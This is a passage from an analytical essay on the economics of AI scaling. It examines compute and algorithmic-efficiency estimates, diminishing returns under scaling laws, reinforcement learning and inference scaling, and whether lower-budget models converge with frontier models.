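If the finding holds, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured progress in methods. The fixed-budget developer described earlier would then gain less from better methods than the assumed 2.8-fold a year. Small experiments would also miss methods that only help in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that even a steady trend can mislead, because it depends on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model trained with ever more compute improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a constant factor of two relative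 to an ordinary transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that work at the scale they have, and forecasts based on the past record would then overstate the slowdown.

Better data have also contributed to progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, much less than the product of the two separate gains. Patel and Han think work on models was valuable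 mainly because it let much larger training runs finish without breaking down. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by all developers, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5-fold |
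| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |

The low figures come from controlled experiments, which include only the improvements that researchers chose to test. The high figures come from comparing released models, so they include everything that changed between the models, including distillation and tuning for the benchmark.

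### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The main counterexample to the first premise is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before.

Epoch attributes this to a change in post-training. Until recently, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Increasing the compute for this training improved results at least as much as increasing pre-training compute by the same proportion. Epoch estimates that the new methods cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold, so $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training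 could match an earlier run that used $200 million and $2 million. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more data, and OpenAI was under pressure from rivals. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch's Josh You, who believes that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

GPT-4.5 doesn't show that scaling had failed. tmychow extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as its extra compute predicted. Results on the combined benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues are similar. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. By their central estimate, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, most of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-5 used less than ten times GPT-4's training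 compute, so the larger training run can explain at most 0.39 of its 1.05-point lead over GPT-4, or 37%. Estimates from individual Llama generations put this maximum between 26% and 44%.

For this pair of models, the first premise is probably false if "compute" means the final training run, but it may still be true if compute is counted more broadly. GPT-5 at that setting uses many more operations on each answer, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were scaling up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon make up a large part of total training compute, so Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 haven't published their training compute, so outsiders can't check the forecast properly.

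The regression in Mertens and colleagues captures almost none of this shift. Its data end in March 2025, and the researchers left out ten reasoning models because they couldn't measure the compute those models use while answering. When they added the models back, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

None of these studies counts the compute developers use to find better methods. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller. If new methods depend on experiments of this size, some of the progress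 the regressions attribute to methods also depended on compute.

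## Whether further scale brings smaller gains

The second premise of the commoditisation argument is that, even if compute drove most past progress, the next tenfold increase may bring a smaller gain than the last. This is true of loss, and was so long before anyone spoke of a slowdown. It is harder to establish whether it is true of the work people want models to do, because the answer depends on how one measures a gain and because developers have found two new ways to use compute since 2024.

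### The arithmetic of diminishing returns

Gundlach and colleagues base their study of fixed-budget models on this scaling law:

L = A·C^(−α) + L₀, with A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7

*L* is the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and *C* is training compute in FLOP. The constant L₀ is the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss.

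A tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, whatever the starting point, because 10^(−0.155) is 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 87, times the compute. Halving it again takes another factor of 87, or about 7,700 times the original compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.59 | 2.29 | |
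| 10²² | 0.42 | 2.12 | 0.18 |
| 10²³ | 0.29 | 1.99 | 0.12 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.09 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.14 | 1.84 | 0.06 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.04 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.07 | 1.77 | 0.03 |

Returns diminish at the same proportional rate throughout the table. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an increase of roughly 70-fold each time. For these budgets, the formula predicts that loss falls by 0.23 in the first step and 0.12 in the second. OpenAI did not train these models by the recipe the formula assumes, so the numbers illustrate the law and are not the models' actual losses. Ord calls both steps very perceptible leaps, even though the predicted improvement in the second was only about half that in the first. The shape of the law is therefore no more reason to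 expect a slowdown now than it was in 2020.

The exponent combines two limits, as Lu (2026) explains in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*. Some of the reducible loss comes from having too few parameters and some from having too little training text. In DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, the first part was proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.34, and the second to the number of tokens to the power −0.28. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. Dividing a compute budget well between the two gives a compute exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

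Ord's best-known figure is much larger than 87. He uses OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, in which loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 and has no floor, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The figures differ mainly because Ord halves the total loss, while the 87 is for halving only the reducible part. Under the later law, the total loss cannot be halved from any point in the table, since even half of 2.29 is below the floor of 1.7. Ord also takes the bend in the Chinchilla curve on a logarithmic chart to mean that returns are even worse than a power law, but a floor would produce the same bend while the reducible part kept falling at its usual rate.

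### The case for a wall

By 2024, many people were predicting that scaling would soon run out. In June, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI scaling myths* that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts text. They wrote that nothing guarantees new abilities will keep appearing, and that developers were running short of good training data. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

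Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters the same month that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and the field was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery". At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pre-training as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he instead dated the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and said an age of research was beginning. He agreed that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but doubted that it would transform everything.

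OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* help explain the disappointment. On an index of many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.2, but OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks before GPT-4.5, had already reached 142.3. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI then quietly retired GPT-4.5. As tmychow's comparison showed, GPT-4.5 improved as much as its extra compute predicted, but OpenAI had achieved a larger gain with o1 by using compute differently.

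Ord's argument in the Forethought essay is about cost, and it does not require the scaling law to break. On many tests, each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by a constant factor, which computer scientists usually take as a sign of brute force. Ord adds that a year of better methods cuts the compute needed by a factor of about three but does not change that constant factor. The comparison with LSTMs suggests that the transformer may be an exception. In Ord's account, developers accepted this kind of scaling because a large company could still afford a run thousands of times larger than any before, and the possible benefits were enormous. He describes the result as "poor but predictable scaling". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepts that the relationship has held over many orders of magnitude.

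Chien-Ping Lu turns the same arithmetic into years. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, imagines a developer that draws the same electrical power every year while efficiency, in operations per unit of energy, doubles γ times a year. After *t* years, loss relative to the start is

R(t) = (1 + (2^(γt) − 1) / (γ ln 2))^(−κ)

The expression in the outer brackets is the total compute so far, as a multiple of the first year's supply, and κ is a scaling exponent of 0.048. To cut loss by 32% without any gains in efficiency, the developer would need about 3,000 years, or 3,000 times as many chips. The formula gives 20 years if efficiency doubles every two years and six years if it doubles every six months.

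In that example, Lu starts from a loss of 1.0 nats and aims for 0.68, at which the model gives the correct token a probability of about one half. Both values are below the floor of 1.7 in the law that Gundlach and colleagues use, so under that law no number of doublings would reach the target. Floors vary with the text and how a model divides it into tokens, but leaving one out makes the example too optimistic. Lu corrected this in 2026 by applying the formula only to the loss above a floor, with an exponent of 0.063. With constant energy use, ten years would then remove 14% of that excess if efficiency stayed the same, 25% if it doubled every two years, and 31% if it doubled every 16 months.

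Lu's efficiency term covers better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, designs that use only part of a model at a time, and software that reduces the time chips sit idle. Both papers make progress conditional on finding such improvements repeatedly, but neither predicts that progress will stop. So far the industry has found them and has also raised its spending. The 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute described earlier would remove about a third of the reducible loss each year, because 14^(−0.155) is 0.66. As long as that growth continues, the reducible loss can keep falling by the same proportion each year despite diminishing returns to compute.

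The most explicit forecast of a wall is *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, December 2025), which plots scores on the MMLU-Pro test against training compute as an S-shaped curve. The curve reaches 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP and 95% at 5.6 × 10²⁵, near where it levels off. Its slope falls from about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP to 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. Shukla summarises this as a gain of 1 to 2 points for each further tenfold increase, and advises investors to look for a valuable application rather than a bigger model. The commoditisation argument depends on that conclusion.

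Shukla anchored the curve on only two models, Meta's Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. But Meta trained Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens, for which the standard formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Anthropic has not published the training compute for Claude 4.1. The exponent is a larger problem. Shukla uses 0.34 from the Chinchilla study as the exponent for compute, but that is the exponent for parameters alone. The exponent for compute is about 0.15. With 0.34, halving the reducible loss takes only 8 times the compute instead of 87. The reducible loss therefore shrinks much too quickly as compute grows, which probably makes the curve flatten too early.

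### Scores that have to flatten

On any test with a maximum score, equal gains in log-odds add fewer points near the top. Mertens and colleagues attribute a log-odds gain of 0.79 to a tenfold increase in compute. That gain adds 19 points to a score of 50% and 5 points to a score of 90%.

| Score before | Score after a tenfold increase | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 19 | 38% |
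| 70% | 84% | 14 | 46% |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 52% |
| 95% | 98% | 3 | 53% |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 54% |

Shukla's 1 to 2 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute is about what a model scoring in the high nineties would gain even if compute still had its full effect on the log-odds. A forecaster who looked only at percentages would think progress had stalled, even though the number of errors would halve with each tenfold increase.

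Log-odds can also hide a slowdown. On that scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is nearly as large as a rise from 50% to 69%, but many users would not notice the first. The slope also may not stay constant. Mertens and colleagues found a lower slope of 0.47 among larger models, which is the closest thing to direct evidence that returns in capability are shrinking at the largest scales, though errors in the compute estimates may explain part of the difference.

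Small gains on single questions matter more when a task has many steps. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the success rate on a task with *p* steps by raising the accuracy on one step to the power *p*. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 12% of 20-step tasks, and one that gets 95% right would complete 36%. On Shukla's curve, those five points take 5.6 times the compute, which looks like a lot for better answers to single questions but less so if it triples the number of completed tasks. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the model never notices a mistake. A model that can correct itself gains less from higher accuracy on each step, because it was already recovering from some of its errors.

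The premise refers to useful gains, and an improvement's value to a buyer might differ greatly from its effect on a benchmark score. OpenAI has published charts showing that its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. A reader raised them with Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum, in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). Ord answered that if compute caused the revenue, then revenue would rise in direct proportion to compute, an exponent of 1.0, while the exponent for loss is about 0.05. He doubted that such a messy relationship would be so neatly proportional, and thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. But Ord also says in the Forethought essay that financial returns could rise much faster than technical quality. Loss curves alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the next tenfold increase in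 compute is worth its price.

### The record since April 2024

Most measures of capability rose faster after the reports of late 2024, whereas a general wall should have slowed them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so it can keep rising after models reach the top of any single test. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. Epoch warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

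| Model | Date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The last score comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, and the others come from its earlier table. The index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the faster pace continued through most of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a change to the index's statistical method in November 2026, so scores published since then may not be comparable with these.

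Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, changed even more. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for much of a rise that large. The rise is about 6.6 in log-odds. At the MMLU-Pro rate of 0.79 per tenfold increase in training compute, it would have required more than a hundred-million-fold increase in 14 months, and no developer came near that. Either scores on this test depend on compute far more strongly than MMLU-Pro scores do, or most of the gain came from something other than larger training runs.

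This evidence counts against Shukla's prediction that the next generation would be only "marginally better". It doesn't refute Shukla's forecast for MMLU-Pro, since models can approach the ceiling of one test while improving elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures: METR's time horizon, the ECI and an index of mathematics tests. The time horizon is an estimate by METR, a research organisation, of the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

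The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for these conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to grade. In a November 2026 report listed in its index of work, Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

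There is also evidence from inside one laboratory, Anthropic. According to Globaia, a secondary source, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress there had about doubled. METR cautioned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

These series are strong evidence against a general wall, but they don't show how much a larger training run improves a model. As Epoch AI notes, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. The index could have risen as it did even if each tenfold increase in pre-training brought smaller gains than the last. The next question for the commoditisation argument is whether the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning will run out too.

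### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In this kind of reinforcement learning (RL), a developer gives a model problems whose answers software can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. With more compute, the developer can run more and longer attempts and use harder problems.

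Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a lot of computation for what the model learns. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens and be marked only right or wrong, whereas in pre-training the model can learn from every token. In October 2025, Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. Both show scores on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One plots the scores against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used to answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell from the spacing that each covered about a hundredfold range. A later chart, for OpenAI's o3, shows scores on another version of the AIME over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

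| What increased | By how much | AIME score | Log-odds per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per answer, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 1.4 |
| RL compute, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 0.7 |
| RL compute, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 0.8 |

The RL line rises half as steeply, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same improvement. Going from 20% to 80% takes a 100-fold increase in compute per answer or a 10,000-fold increase in RL. On other tests, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which is consistent with this if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL. The value of 0.7 or 0.8 is close to the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found for pre-training, but it comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that the two are equally efficient.

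To compare RL with pre-training, Ord uses earlier estimates that making a training run 100 times larger, roughly one step between GPT generations, improves a model as much as using 1,000 times as much compute per answer. By his rule, getting the same improvement from RL would take a million times as much RL training. This figure combines several rough conversions, and an error in any of them changes its exponent.

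RL nevertheless brought large gains for little extra compute at first, because developers started with so little RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying RL compute by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

| RL compute as a share of pre-training compute | Total training compute multiplied by |
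|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 |

According to a chart xAI presented in July 2025, its Grok 4 model used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought the other leading laboratories were not far behind. By his estimate, the industry had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million, which he considered impossible in the foreseeable future. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

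Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* similarly concludes that once reasoning training takes up most of the available training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a February reply to Ord, disputes that the returns are as poor as he calculates, objecting that he read the slopes off a few points on charts without numbers. RL methods are also improving. In one experiment that Epoch cites, scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute under a newer method as under GRPO, a common older one. If a doubled slope held at the frontier, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times as much. Epoch concedes that the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3. Epoch also says that OpenAI had little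 reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the cost, and that much of the later effort went into new kinds of task instead of further progress in mathematics and coding.

Both slopes are too uncertain to support a forecast on their own. Ord's cost argument is stronger because it assumes only that RL has grown from a tiny share of training compute to a large one. Even with much better methods, no developer can again increase its RL compute a millionfold for the price of one extra pre-training run.

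### Longer reasoning

The other way to use more compute is to let a trained model work longer. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a problem that needs more calculation needs more tokens. The model can write out intermediate steps, which lets it use earlier results, check them and try another approach when one fails. A user can also run the model several times and keep the best answer. RL teaches the model to use the extra tokens well.

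Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, attributes most of the improvement from the first reasoning models to this longer reasoning. In an example from *How Well Does RL Scale?*, RL brought a modest gain when answers stayed the same length, while a much larger gain came from making answers about 30 times as long. The developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time somebody uses the model. A company that already spends more on running models than on training them can't often multiply its running costs by 30. Ord also considers this a weaker kind of progress because it gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

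Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether rising compute per task means models are becoming less efficient. Models have begun to take on larger tasks, which use more compute just as a larger job takes a person more hours. Redwood concludes that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable growth in inference compute. A better test would measure whether new models need more compute to complete the same task.

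In its reply, Epoch AI gives an example of the cost of a given benchmark score falling. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27% of FrontierMath problems correctly. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that first costs $50,000 costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, though much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models.

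Epoch expects limits to these savings. Some of them come from distillation, and models below a certain size may not be capable of general work. Distilled models also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the measured savings may be larger than the real ones.

Ord and Epoch agree on more than their titles suggest. Epoch accepts that much of RL's benefit comes from longer outputs, and that the first model to do a hard new task may be costly to run, but argues that this cost soon falls for anyone willing to wait. The leading developers can't wait, because they pay the initial price every time they extend the frontier. Falling costs therefore weaken Ord's claim that users face a lasting burden, but they do not show that the next advance at the frontier will be cheaper than the last.

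In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. If agent capacity keeps growing at that rate, operators could run the same number of tasks with ten times as much computation per task after about 18 months.

In the February 2026 discussion, Ord predicted that scaling would contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, though he did not rule out a new form of scaling that would restore its contribution. He expected only a little slowing in 2026, because RL still had room to grow and new data centres were about to open, and appreciable slowing in 2027 or later. The strong results of 2026 are therefore consistent with his forecast. He also warned that benchmarks might be late to show the change. Many do not account for the cost of each answer, so developers can keep scores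 rising for a time by spending more per answer, and most test the kinds of checkable problems on which RL works best.

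## Whether cheaper models catch up with the best

Because returns diminish as spending grows, the developer that spends the most gains the least from spending more. The commoditisation argument infers from this that cheaper models will catch up. Gundlach and colleagues turned this inference into a mathematical model in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. A year later, their research group at MIT showed that the result holds for some measures of capability but not for others.

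### Two developers on one curve

In the model, two developers start with the same budget and the same methods. Both gain from better chips (*h* = 1.4) and better methods (*m* = 2.8), but only one also raises its spending (*s* = 3.57). These are the yearly growth factors used earlier. Each developer's loss follows the scaling law from the previous section. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the floor L₀, which leaves this gap after *t* years:

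gap(t) = A·C₀^(−α) × [(hm)^(−αt) − (hms)^(−αt)]

C₀ is the compute that the starting budget buys, and A = 1070 and α = 0.155 as before. The fixed-budget developer still has a share (hm)^(−αt) of its original reducible loss, and its rival has a share (hms)^(−αt). The gap opens because the rival's loss falls faster. But the rival soon has little reducible loss left to remove, while the fixed-budget developer is still improving quickly. The gap peaks at the moment when both losses are falling at the same speed:

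t = ln[ln(hms) / ln(hm)] / (α·ln s)

With these growth factors, ln(hms) is 2.64 and ln(hm) is 1.37. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 0.66, and dividing it by 0.155 × 1.27 gives about 3.3 years. Gundlach and colleagues start both developers at $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ operations at their price of 10¹⁷ per dollar.

| Year | Spending of the growing developer | Its reducible loss | Reducible loss on a fixed $1,000 | Gap |
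|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks at about 0.20 nats and has more than halved by year ten, when one developer is spending 336,000 times as much as the other.

The starting budget does not affect how long the gap takes to peak, counting from the date when that budget was enough to train a frontier model. A larger budget makes the gap smaller throughout, by about two-thirds if the budget is 1,000 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues put the starting date for $1,000 at 2017. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and for a budget of that size they place the leader's greatest advantage in the early to mid-2020s.

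The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With the value of 0.057 that Gundlach and colleagues take from OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, the formula gives a peak at nine years, which they round to about ten. A leader's advantage in loss could then grow for most of a decade before it began to shrink.

The leader's later spending has a modest effect on the gap. If that spending stopped growing after five years, the gap in year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. Gundlach and colleagues also find that a halt in investment has little effect on the gap, because by then the leader is getting little for its money.

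Although the difference in loss between the two developers shrinks, the leader's advantage grows by other measures. Effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the fixed-budget developer and 14-fold for the leader, so the fixed-budget developer needs ten years to get where the leader was after 5.2. Its lag grows by almost half a year every year, without limit. The ratio between the two reducible losses also keeps growing, from 1.8 in year three to about 7 in year ten.

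Gundlach and colleagues illustrate a gap in loss with an ideal observer who knows the probability each model gives to every token of a human text and reads until 95% sure which model predicts it better. The expected number of tokens is 2.65 divided by the gap, so the observer needs 13 tokens when the gap peaks and 30 in year ten. The models become harder to tell apart, but a couple of lines of text are still enough. A person who couldn't see the probabilities would need far more text.

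### From loss to test scores

Loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is to customers, so Gundlach and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The gap in scores between the leader and cheaper models is small at first, then grows, and eventually closes. If a task needs several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. It also peaks lower, mostly because no model in the sample scored above 80%. The curve levels off there, which limits the success rate on five answers in a row to 33%.

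A separate calculation covers users who only run models and pay a fixed price per token. The cost of running a model of given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year, so each year these users can afford a model that is effectively nine times larger. Under the Chinchilla rule, training a model nine times larger takes 81 times as much compute. With the yearly gain from better training methods, the model they can afford improves as if its training compute grew 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold at the frontier. A user who could afford only a thousandth of the frontier's effective compute would catch up in two and a half years. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge some double counting, because part of the ninefold fall comes from better training.

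They then compared the model with scores and prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models. The gap on MMLU-Pro between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply, which fits the calculation for users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its research on the subject, includes a similar finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

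The test of the training model was inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues had no figures for training compute, so they grouped models by number of parameters, which developers publish only for open models. Parameter count is a rough proxy for compute because many developers now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, or distil them from larger ones. On this measure, the gap appeared constant or growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that models with 7 billion parameters were last at the frontier around 2023, so the theory predicts that the gap will peak around 2027. A gap still open in 2025 is consistent with that prediction, but the largest gap in the data came in 2023 and 2024, years earlier than predicted.

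Gundlach and colleagues argue that models converge because they all approach the same fixed target, the distribution of human text. They are unsure whether their theory applies to reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data, which change the target. This is a large exception because reinforcement learning supplied much of the progress after 2024. They also make an exception for competition, where a tiny advantage in skill may decide who wins.

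### Measures with and without a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues asked which measures of performance behave like loss. They consider any measure P(C) that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. They call it "meek" if

P(bᵗ·C₀) − P(aᵗ·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every pair of growth factors *b* > *a* > 1 and every starting compute C₀. In the example above, *b* is 14 and *a* is 3.9. A measure that fails this condition is "mighty", which means that the leader keeps a permanent advantage, though not necessarily a growing one.

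If two developers' compute keeps growing forever, the gap between their models' scores shrinks towards zero on any measure with an upper limit, because both scores approach that limit. This includes every test scored from 0 to 100%.

A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also requires its growth relative to log log *C* to settle into a steady rise or fall.) The logarithms of the two developers' compute, *t*·ln *b* + ln C₀ and *t*·ln *a* + ln C₀, still move apart, but their ratio approaches ln *b*/ln *a*. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference, which approaches 0.66 for these developers. A measure that grows as log log *C* therefore leaves a fixed gap, and one that grows more slowly lets the gap close.

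Very few measures that anyone would care about grow as slowly as log log *C*, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.13 when compute rises from 10²⁰ to 10²⁷ FLOP. In practice, then, a leader with ever more compute keeps its advantage on any measure that has no ceiling.

The same capability can often be measured against a fixed opponent or against rivals. In the standard model behind chess ratings, each player's chance of winning is proportional to their strength, and an advantage of 400 Elo points means ten times the strength. Against Kasparov, at 2850, an engine rated 3250 should score 91%, one rated 3650 should score 99%, and one rated 4050 should score 99.9%. Somebody who only wants to beat Kasparov will soon stop caring which engine they have, and as Fogelson and colleagues point out, any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion. But each of these engines would still score 91% against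 the next one down. Studies of Hex and other board games found that Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, so strength rises as a power of compute and can keep growing until play approaches perfection.

On long tasks, too, reducing errors has diminishing returns by one measure but not by another. As calculated earlier, a model with an error rate of ε per step completes *n* steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The length it completes half the time is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε), or roughly 0.69/ε. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises success on a 50-step task from 61% to 78% and doubles the length completed half the time from 69 steps to 138. Each further halving adds less to the success rate on the 50-step task but doubles that length again.

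Suppose the two developers from the first table both start with an error rate of 1% per step, and each developer's error rate falls in proportion to its reducible loss.

| Year | Success on 50 steps, growing budget | Success on 50 steps, fixed budget | Length done half the time, growing budget | Length done half the time, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 61% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
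| 3 | 86% | 77% | 236 steps | 130 steps |
| 10 | 99% | 94% | 4,100 steps | 580 steps |

For the same models, the gap in success rate falls from 10 points to 5 between year three and year ten, while the gap in length grows from about 100 steps to 3,500.

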